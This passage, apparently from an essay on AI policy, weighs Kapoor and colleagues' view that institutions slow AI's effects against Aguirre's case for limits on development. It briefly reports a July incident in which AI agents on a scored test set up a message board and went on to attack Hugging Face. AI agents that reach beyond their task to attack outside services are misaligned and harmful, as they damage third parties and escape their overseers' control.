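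The July incident supports part of their view and counts against another part. The agents were taking an automatically scored test, the kind of task on which Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to be strongest. But they could do damage without any organisation changing first. They set up their main message board on the evening of 8 July and were attacking Hugging Face by the 11th. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, which delays the benefits far more than it delays an attack by agents that are already running.

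Aguirre could accept most of their programme. He also wants new institutions, and suggests using AI to help people check where information comes from, settle disputes and coordinate on problems like climate change. But he disagrees that institutions can adapt without a limit on what developers build in the meantime. By his count, three and a half years passed between the first proposal for the EU's AI Act and its entry into force, and in a similar period AI went from early chatbots to agents that shop.
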